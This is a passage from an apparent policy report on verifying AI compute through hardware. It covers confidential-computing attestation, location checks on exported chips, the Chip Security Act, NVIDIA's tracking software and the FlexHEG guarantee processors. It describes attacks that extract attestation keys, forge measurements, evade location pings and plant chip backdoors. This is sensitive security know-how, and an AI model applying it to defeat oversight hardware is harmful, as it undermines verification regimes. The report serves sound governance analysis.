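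The risk that a chip vendor poses to each party depends on whether the vendor is more likely to help the verifier or the prover. When American inspectors check a Chinese data centre full of NVIDIA chips, the vendor comes from the verifier's country, so the inspectors have little reason to fear that it helped the prover falsify the records. The Chinese operator, however, has to worry that the chips contain a hidden function for leaking weights, or that a firmware update will make them disclose more than the agreement allows. The operator can control the cables that leave the building, but it has to let the signed reports out, and they could carry hidden data. A vendor that kept copies of the device keys could also forge evidence of a violation, and the operator would struggle to prove that its chips had never signed it.

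If Chinese inspectors were checking an American data centre that used the same chips, NVIDIA, perhaps under orders from the US government, could sign firmware that skips the logging, or give the operator keys to sign false certificates. Every signature would pass the inspectors' check, so the certificates would give them no more assurance than the prover's own statements.

Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies. The verifier could arrange for the vendor's authority to approve firmware to be revoked and transferred to another party. The two sides could work out the correct hashes together by simulating an honest start-up on hardware that protects the prover's secrets. The vendor could also disclose its design so that inspectors could compare it with sampled chips (see the section on FlexHEG). Shavit recommended open-source designs for the root of trust, such as the Google-led OpenTitan.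 But the verifier would have to confirm that the open component controls the chip. It would also have to examine the memory that holds the first piece of firmware, because malicious firmware that measures itself can report a false hash.

A reciprocal agreement between the two countries would create both situations at once if they used the same American chips. It would be worse if each used chips from its own industry, because both verifiers would then face a vendor allied with the prover.

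A neutral vendor would have no motive to help either side, but few candidates exist. Baker and colleagues name four AI chip designers that had built or announced some form of Confidential Computing: NVIDIA and Google in the United States, Huawei in China, and Graphcore in Britain, an American ally. The vendor's home government might also pressure it. Neutrality is more plausible within one country, where a regulator checks an AI company and the chipmaker has no stake in the result.

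A neutral vendor can still make mistakes, and it is hard for outsiders to look for them. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX, a system similar to AMD's, its reviewers did not have access to the source code of one component. Even if the vendor is honest and its design has no serious mistakes, the verifier still has to consider whether the prover can defeat the chip physically.

### When the attacker owns the machine

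Vendors designed Confidential Computing for customers who rent computers. *AMD SEV-SNP* treats the cloud company's software as untrusted but assumes that the company won't physically attack the chips. A cloud company has a reputation to protect and little to gain from tampering with its own servers. In compute verification, the owner of the data center is the party that might cheat. It can experiment on its own machines in private for as long as it likes, ruining a few while it develops an attack that it can then use on the rest.

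This also changes which guarantees matter, because a prover gains nothing by reading its own data. The hardware must keep the device key secret from the prover, who could use it to sign false reports. It must also prevent the prover from changing the stored measurements to make unapproved software appear approved. If the verifier has supplied secret test questions, the hardware must hide those too. Research published in 2025 and 2026 showed that each of these protections can fail on commercial servers.

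Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with fully trusted, up-to-date status. Their equipment included second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign reports for machines that had no protection at all. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software outside any protected environment, using a report from an NVIDIA chip in a different computer. The same method extracted secret keys from protected programs on AMD's newest server processors.

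In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it was the first attack of its kind to alter protected data on an up-to-date Intel TDX system, where earlier ones could only read it. The team changed the measurement that shows which software a protected machine started with, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a smaller effect on AMD's system. A year earlier, KU Leuven had announced an attack that broke both companies' protections with a module that cost under 50 euros, but it worked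 only on an older type of memory.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and both companies answered DDRop in the same way. AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025, offered as an extra layer of defence, for a flaw that required physical access. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for customers who can choose a cloud company they trust, but it means vendors do not promise the protection a verifier would need.

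Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update the memory encryption in its current processors, and SC Media reports that no simple software patch will stop DDRop. A lasting fix would require new processors. To protect the large memories of cloud servers, the vendors deliberately gave up some safeguards that earlier and smaller systems had.

Some failures did not require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from ETH Zurich, disclosed in April 2026, that forged AMD attestation reports using only software and succeeded every time. AMD accepted responsibility in this case, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists mitigations that it has released or plans to release. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported that a root secret could be extracted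 from the first generation of AMD processors with this system, again using only software. AMD uses that secret to derive the keys that are supposed to show which firmware version a chip is running, so a chip that appears fully updated may not be.

A prover could also have an honest machine answer the verifier in place of a dishonest one, using the kind of substitution described in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The article covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks in which a client checks a genuine server but ends up sending its data to a different one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

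These results weaken an assumption in Shavit's scheme. He accepted that an owner with unlimited access could defeat a chip's attestation, but expected most attacks to damage the chip in ways an inspector would notice. The devices used in TEE.fail and DDRop sit outside the processor, and a prover could presumably remove them before an inspection.

### The case for on-chip verification

The main advantage of signed reports is that they record the computation directly. With every other technical method, the verifier has to infer what a chip did from its power use, its network traffic or a repeat of some of its work. Each of these inferences can miss hidden activity, as Kimpson and colleagues found for power readings. A sound certificate would identify the exact code, data and model, and the verifier could apply a new rule by changing the software, without installing new equipment in the prover's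 building.

The attacks also look less decisive at the scale of a large training run, provided that the verifier keeps a register of device keys, so that each key can account only for its own machine's hours. Without a register, a single stolen key could sign for a whole hall of servers. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of Confidential Computing are already adopting lists of approved processors and checks on their location, the subject of the next section. By Shavit's figures, a run of about 10^26 operations takes some 4,000 H100 chips a year, or about 500 servers of eight chips each. The prover would have to tamper with all of these servers, and Baker and colleagues would place tamper-evident cameras around them. But if one technician needs an hour per server, the whole job takes about three months, so the cameras and inspectors would provide most of the deterrence and the chip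 very little.

Better hardware could shift that balance. Security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended giving the chip a dedicated region for security functions, kept simple so that engineers can examine it thoroughly. Leading AI chips lack such a region. Chip companies have had little commercial reason to accept slower or later products in return for stronger security, and states that wanted dependable certificates might have to replace millions of chips. But AI companies want to protect their model weights from theft, which gives vendors a reason to improve the same features even without a treaty.

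Confidential computing is already well established commercially. NVIDIA sells AI chips with the feature, and Meta relies on trusted execution environments for Private Processing in WhatsApp. The UK AI Security Institute piloted the technology for confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Workload certificates are at an earlier stage. Developers released a limited open-source version in 2023, and *PAL*M* (2026) presents a way to attest to properties of large generative models on Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 chips. It assumes that both vendors' hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. These assumptions suit a regulator checking a company in its own country much better than a state checking a rival.

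## Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States mostly wants to know which country its exported AI chips are in, which is simpler than knowing what they did, as a workload certificate would record. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to many places, and smugglers have moved chips to China through intermediaries. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, calls this diversion indisputable, though nobody knows its volume.

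The foreign buyer is the prover, and the verifier is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The company that designed the chip usually helps BIS. The roles are not reciprocal, because the main bill on the subject would not require location checks on chips inside the United States.

### From a delay to a distance

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A delay-based location check uses this limit in four steps:

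1. A *landmark server*, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private device key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light. The chip cannot have been further away than the result.

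Each millisecond of round-trip delay adds 150 km to the chip's maximum distance from the server. The buyer cannot prepare the reply in advance because the number the server sends is unpredictable, and a computer near the server cannot answer for the chip because only the chip has the key. That computer could forward the number to a chip in another country, but this takes extra time and makes the chip look further away.

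Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 30 km from a landmark server in Singapore. The server receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, so the chip was within 600 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, or about 20 through optical fibre, where light is slower. The chip was therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. But the 600 km circle also includes most of peninsular Malaysia and a large part of Sumatra, so the reply does not show that the chip was in Johor.

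Most of those 4 milliseconds went on network equipment and signing, since the trip to Johor and back takes only 0.3 milliseconds by direct fibre. If the chip normally needs 3 milliseconds to sign, the verifier could subtract that time and reduce the circle's radius to 150 km. But it is safer to count the whole delay, because if the buyer managed to run the key on a faster processor, that processor could be up to 450 km further away than the reduced circle suggests.

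A slow reply proves very little. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen and Shanghai, but it may still be in Johor behind a congested network. The verifier can send a hundred messages and keep only the fastest reply, because a single fast reply is enough to prove that the chip is near. With several landmark servers, the verifier can draw a circle of possible locations around each one and narrow the area to where the circles overlap.

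### What a fast reply leaves open

The reply proves only that something holding the chip's key was within 600 km at that moment. A buyer who had copied the key could leave it on a small computer in Johor and send the chip to Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. The TEE.fail attack extracted such keys cheaply from Intel servers, though not from NVIDIA chips. Still, a smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip, which makes smuggling more expensive but not impossible.

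Disconnecting a chip from the landmark server is easier than faking its location. The verifier can't tell from a missing response whether the owner is evading the check, because honest owners also have chips that break or sit in storage. Somebody therefore has to know where each chip should be. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for this, even when a chip changes hands several times, and sending inspectors to follow up suspicious cases. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer, for instance, might lose sales by reporting its own customers.

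CSET judges this combination of timed replies and inspections the most robust and feasible option, but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. It expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. Timed replies would also cover a weakness of inspections, since an empty server casing may satisfy an inspector who counts boxes but cannot sign a random number. US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro used dummy casings and falsified paperwork to help divert about $2.5 billion of NVIDIA-powered servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

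Location checks don't show who is using a chip. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, a data centre in Johor can rent its chips to a company in Beijing without moving them. The Commerce Department addressed this with a separate rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has also capped the share of computing services that cloud providers may sell to customers in China at 49%. To check either condition, the verifier needs customer records, which are much more sensitive than a chip's rough position.

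### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker with a say over this, agreed on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

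The final wording may differ slightly from the detailed version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in June. That version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Several methods qualify:

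- periodic audits at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that controls them or another body the department considers reliable
- "ping-based" checks through a trusted landmark server, which is the method described above

The department may choose different methods for different regions and companies, so the Act might not lead to timed replies everywhere. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating items beforehand. Verifiers pick their challenges at random to prevent the same kind of preparation.

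The June text would also let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and oblige chip designers and sellers to supply the information. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch (a way to turn the chip off remotely), a geofence that restricts the chip outside an approved area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It does not forbid these measures either, and it requires later reviews of "enhanced" mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use.

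The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost the government $12 million through 2031, for ten more full-time employees at BIS.

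### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA already offers software that reports where its chips are. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, mainly to monitor power use, temperature and faults, and made it generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. A program called the agent runs on the customer's server and streams readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the customer can view them. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and publishes its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

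The software estimates location partly from the timing of messages between the customer's systems and NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reports that the estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. Such an estimate is useful for an honest customer, but it is weaker than a maximum distance based on a signed reply. The service can also check signed attestation reports from the chips, daily or on demand, but only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H20.

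NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* lets the customer download an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA, according to its release notes. The signature shows that the report came from NVIDIA's service, but much of the data in it comes from an agent on the prover's own machine. Data from an honest customer can also look suspicious. One update fixed a fault that gave several GB200 chips the same serial number. An inspector might see the same duplication if a smuggler had cloned a chip's identity.

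Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for some cloud companies. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain how the audits would verify location. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, about as many as one very large data centre holds.

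The customer and NVIDIA's cloud service therefore both hold data from the software, and BIS can see some of it in an audit. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer. This may not reassure foreign buyers, since the June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department demand location information from NVIDIA.

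### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. NVIDIA had designed this chip for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It published no technical evidence with the summons.

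NVIDIA denied the allegation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never should, because hackers could exploit such features. He accepted optional software under the owner's control, such as the feature that finds a lost phone, but rejected it as a model for controls built into the hardware. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had nevertheless urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

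NVIDIA repeated its denial when it announced the location software that December. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that even if NVIDIA found smuggled chips in China with the software, it could not switch them off. By late 2026, Eastland reports, NVIDIA had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China and told investors to expect no revenue there. This is weak evidence about the backdoor fear, because American restrictions and China's wish to promote its own chips would also explain it. The rule for neoclouds has meanwhile weakened Reber's distinction, because those companies can no longer opt out of Fleet Intelligence, though it is still software and not a hidden circuit.

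The dispute was hard to settle because a location check needs a secret key that the buyer cannot read, firmware that only the designer can approve, and regular messages from abroad, all of which a tool for spying or shutdown could also use. The buyer sees random-looking numbers go in and signatures come out, and would see the same if the chip also had a hidden function. NVIDIA could not prove that no such function existed, and the Chinese regulator could make the accusation without having found one.

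### Would a narrow function reassure the buyer?

Supporters of the bill reply that a location check has only one narrow function. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. Scher and Thiergart add that these checks may reveal only a chip's general location. The buyer can also read an open-source agent's code before installing it.

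Limiting chips to short location replies is a good answer to the fear of surveillance. Suppose each chip sends one 100-byte reply a day, and the buyer blocks all other traffic to the verifier. Even if every byte secretly carried stolen data, 100,000 chips together could leak only 10 megabytes a day, and copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 270 years. A short password or encryption key could still get out within a day, so the buyer would have to keep such secrets away from the chips. Fleet Intelligence sends much more than this, continuously streaming data on how heavily the customer uses its chips and how much power they draw. A buyer worried about surveillance could reasonably ask for a version that answers location checks and sends nothing else.

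The argument works less well against shutdown, because a command to turn off a chip can be very short. The random number in a location check might be 32 bytes long, enough to hold a secret code that the buyer could not tell from any other random number. The buyer could install a gateway at the data centre that hashes the number together with one of its own and passes the result to the chip, so that nobody outside could choose what the chip received. The gateway would send its own number back with the signature so that the server could still check the reply. But this would not stop a timer already built into the chip or a shutdown command hidden in a firmware update, and reading the agent's source code would reveal neither.

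A narrow location check adds little to these dangers for a Malaysian buyer, who already depends on NVIDIA's firmware for everything the chips do. A designer willing to install a secret off switch could have done so without a location check. A Chinese buyer has more reason to worry, because the export controls target its government as a rival. Both buyers would also have to trust that the check will stay narrow, even though NVIDIA can change the firmware and the June text would let the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms later.

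## FlexHEG: a jointly vetted processor sealed in with the AI chip

Signed workload records and location checks both depend on the company that designed the chip, because its firmware helps produce the evidence. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple propose adding a second, much smaller processor whose design both sides have examined. They call this a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned a three-part study of the idea.

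*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main components. A *guarantee processor* sits beside the AI chip, observes its work and checks it against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* surrounds both and protects them from tampering. If the work complied, the guarantee processor signs a certificate of compliance, while the code, data and weights stay inside. The prover owns the whole device and can show the certificate to the verifier.

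The same hardware could also enforce rules, for example by stopping the chip when a training run reaches an agreed size, but this requires a stronger enclosure. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to verify past work, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to fear that an inspector will find a broken seal. That risk doesn't deter a state that openly abandons the agreement, so to enforce a promise about future work, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could bypass the guarantee processor.

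### What the guarantee processor sees

The guarantee processor can be far weaker than the chip it monitors. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing blocks, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of them. It could then redo about half a percent of the chip's calculations, picked at random, and compare the results. Because it is small and doesn't have to be fast, its designers could publish everything about it without giving away the AI chip's trade secrets.

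A prover could feed false readings to a processor that only plugs into the server. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer an *interlock*, a component on the only route by which data and instructions reach the chip. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through the interlock, so it relies less on knowledge of the chip's internal workings.

The most promising place for an outside developer to put an interlock is the network card, which links a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already replace this card, and Amazon fits its own into NVIDIA racks. But neighbouring chips also exchange data through separate links, which on the H100 are about seven times as fast as the connection to the network card. An interlock in the card would miss that traffic, so the enclosure would probably have to surround all the chips that share those links, sometimes a whole rack.

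Interlocks can also encrypt the data that travels between enclosures. Each interlock gives its key only to others on an approved list, so a chip outside the scheme can't join the work, and nobody who taps the cable can read the weights. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on the H100's fast links would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting the slower connection would take 0.5%.

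Manufacturers could instead build the guarantee processor into the AI chip, where it would be hardest for an attacker to reach. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would displace older ones in leading AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts. An add-on for existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to detach.

### Counting operations across a cluster

Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10^26 operations. An operator could break it by describing one large run as several small, unrelated ones, and each chip on its own would appear to be doing ordinary arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne propose a count that travels with the data:

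1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The chip's interlock picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock adds to the count as its own chip works.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock puts a log in front. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. For a chip already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

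For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000. With a single running total, B would have reported 3,000, and A would have counted its own 2,000 twice. A log covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. When the model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate of the log, and the verifier can compare the sum with the limit.

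The operator might try to hide how many operations went into a model by exporting it half-trained and bringing it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, the interlock hashes all incoming data and logs the hash. An auditor who has inspected the data can then vouch for it. Alternatively, the interlock can accept only data whose hash was recorded months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, a run of 10^27 would need ten stages, and the delays between them would add up to more than two years.

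The weak point is step 2, because an interlock outside the chip still has to determine how many operations the chip performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to it or its power use. The counters are only as trustworthy as the chip's designer, and Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings limit hidden computation only loosely. The method can also miss a chip that produced only failed attempts at training examples and sent nothing to other chips, because its operations would not appear in any other chip's log.

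Counting is one of the easier guarantees, because each interlock needs only a short summary of what the others did. Other guarantees are harder. To check whether a cluster is doing reinforcement learning, for example, the guarantee processors might need a record of every operation and data transfer. Petrie and Aarne propose that the operator declare each operation as it happens while the guarantee processors recompute random samples. They estimate that the declarations would amount to roughly 10 kilobytes per chip per second, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about a gigabyte every second. That is too much for each guarantee processor to store, so the processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable breakthrough available but expect it to take a lot of research.

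### The enclosure

Manufacturers have put small security chips in protective enclosures for decades. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

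An enclosure that responds to tampering can have a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and other sensors detect lasers, voltage spikes and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect an attack, the device erases its keys and, where the rules require it, destroys the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it.

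Another design derives the secret key from the mesh's exact electrical properties, which differ from one enclosure to the next (a *physically unclonable function*). Drilling through the wall changes those properties, so the device loses its key and can no longer sign certificates. But generating a key this way may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

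AI chips are harder to enclose than security chips because they get so hot. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat through a wall meant to keep probes out. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside, or a sealed loop of liquid that transfers its heat at the wall.

AI hardware also breaks down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or almost nine a day, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. A technician who opens an enclosure to replace a part has the access that an attacker wants. A small enclosure needs fewer repairs because it contains fewer parts, but it has to fit one model of chip. A rack-sized enclosure is easier to design and could hold spare chips to postpone repairs.

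To verify past work, Petrie and Aarne would start with tamper-evident seals, locks and cameras like those inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some older seals can reportedly be defeated, but a prover would have to do this undetected on a large share of its chips.

### Who approves a new rule

A guarantee processor would accept firmware only if at least *k* of *n* parties named in advance had signed it, rather than accepting anything the manufacturer had signed. Suppose there are five parties, two from each of two rival blocs and one neutral, and an update needs four signatures. If either bloc withheld its two signatures, only three would remain, so neither bloc could impose a rule on the other. However, either bloc could also block the repair of a security flaw.

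The number of signatures an update requires can depend on what it changes. In Petrie and Aarne's example, replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while adjusting a number within an agreed range would need fewer approvals. An update can also change who has to approve later updates, so the parties would have reason to restrict such updates most tightly.

The chip's owner might refuse to install an approved update. If the device only issues certificates, this is a minor problem, because each certificate shows which version of the rules it covers and the verifier can reject an old one. If the device has to enforce the rules, the owner needs a reason to update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a licence that expires and names the oldest version allowed. The guarantee processor would stop the chip if it had no valid licence. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore an update for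 up to three months.

Whoever issues the licences could also withhold them to shut down the prover's data centres. To limit this power, Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent, irrevocable fallback that would keep the chips running at reduced speed. But nobody could then repair a flaw in the fallback without the cooperation of the chips' owners.

### How rivals could vet one processor

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could come to trust the same device. The states could start from existing open-source designs, such as OpenTitan or the operating system kernel seL4, and have experts from all sides review them. But a subtle weakness can survive public scrutiny. Observers have speculated that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Reviewers would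 therefore want a justification for every design choice.

Very suspicious states might accept only a new design that they developed together. Aarne and Petrie think joint development may matter most for the enclosure, because physical defences are harder to prove correct than software. But they also warn that a state that helps design the enclosure could steer the design towards a wall that a particular laser can defeat.

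If the two sides cannot work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock unless both gave the same output. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching backdoor in the other, though either side could still sabotage the chip by making its processor give a different output. Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, one from each side. Alternatively, each state could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be strong.

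Duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would accept an added cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support.

To make sure the factory builds the approved design, Aarne and Petrie would place cameras and representatives of each bloc there and, where feasible, lock the production machines to that design. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. The devices would go to randomly chosen test sites and customers, so that an attacker could not steer an altered batch to its own data centres.

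Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. In a full teardown, they strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under a microscope and compare the pictures with the published layout. This destroys the chip, so they can only do it to a sample.

If an attacker alters 1,000 devices, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 98% if the attacker alters 4,000, roughly the number that Shavit's figures imply for a run of 10^26 operations in a year. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model may require only one compromised device, which has a one in a thousand chance of ending up in the sample.

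Aarne and Petrie propose that, once the devices are in use, a registry would record who owns each one and inspectors would examine random samples for tampering. The devices would also record when they lost power, and owners would have to explain any outages, because an attacker would probably switch a chip off before opening it.

All of this is easier if the processor does less. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify compliance with rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It describes one scheme that uses narrow-purpose verification hardware and a separate data centre that all sides have checked. A FlexHEG processor, by contrast, has to run whatever program a future rule requires, so examiners have to consider many more ways it could misbehave.

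### What an inspection can miss

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed attacks on chips from design through manufacturing, along with the available countermeasures. They found that no single technique provides sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues, who summarise this as a finding about highly capable adversaries, list three of the attacks, each of which gets around a different check:

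- A company that supplies a ready-made circuit block hides a backdoor in it. The finished chip matches the published layout perfectly, because the backdoor is part of the layout. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is little transparency about the security of such blocks.
- The factory alters the dopants, trace impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. It adds and moves nothing, so the layout looks right. Cankaya writes that researchers have demonstrated such an attack and that it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.
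- Somebody replaces the piece of silicon inside a chip's package. If this happens after the teardown sample has been drawn, the sampled chips look fine, and only an examination of the replaced chip would reveal the swap.

No software update can repair any of these once the chip is in use, so Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for chips where an attack would do the most harm. They also suggest neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share data without exposing their secrets. They still hope such measures could support cooperation between geopolitical rivals.

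### How far the work has come

Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip through detailed power measurements. The prototype works from outside the chip, so it tests much less than the full design, which needs an interlock and an enclosure.

They wanted the full system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Their plan for an independent project would cost $10 million to $100 million. The estimates for its parts total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, including 2 to 10 for a basic tamper-evident enclosure. If the parts fit easily into existing servers, deployment could follow within two to four years. If not, deployment would have to wait for chip designers to build them in.

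Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware anyway to protect their model weights. They also think developers could build the rule-checking software on existing Confidential Computing systems before dedicated hardware exists. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already working on signed training records of this kind.

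### Can rivals trust the same chip?

In June 2026, Cankaya recommended that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" work on general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states are both meant to trust. FlexHEG's central component, the guarantee processor, runs general programs, so the recommendation applies to it. He cites the dopant attack and the failed attempts at shared electronics for nuclear verification. He adds that securing a processor well enough for even one country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure, while he wants a system that states could install within weeks or months.

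Aarne and Petrie base their argument on the track record of existing security hardware and open-source projects, and on the difficulty of defeating many safeguards at once. To plant a backdoor, an attacker would have to alter production machines while rival inspectors watched, send the altered chips through a test site it had also corrupted, and avoid having any of them picked for teardown. They consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, though nobody has yet built the production system they describe.

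The earlier nuclear projects failed, but that doesn't prove that a better-funded one with supervised factories would fail too. The dopant attack is a more serious objection because it undermines the teardown, which is meant to catch whatever the other safeguards miss. Supervising the factory would still make the attack harder. Cheating on a large training run would require thousands of altered chips, so supervision and teardowns together might deter a state that fears exposure. They give the prover much less assurance that its model is safe, because a single altered chip could leak it.

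Under Cankaya's alternative, each side relies only on its own processors, and the two sides need to jointly inspect only simple optical parts. Some risk remains, since another expert in Semiconductor Engineering warns that foreign spies could infiltrate a domestic chip factory. The two approaches can also be combined. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could create mutual trust and add another layer of defence, but their system does not depend on this.

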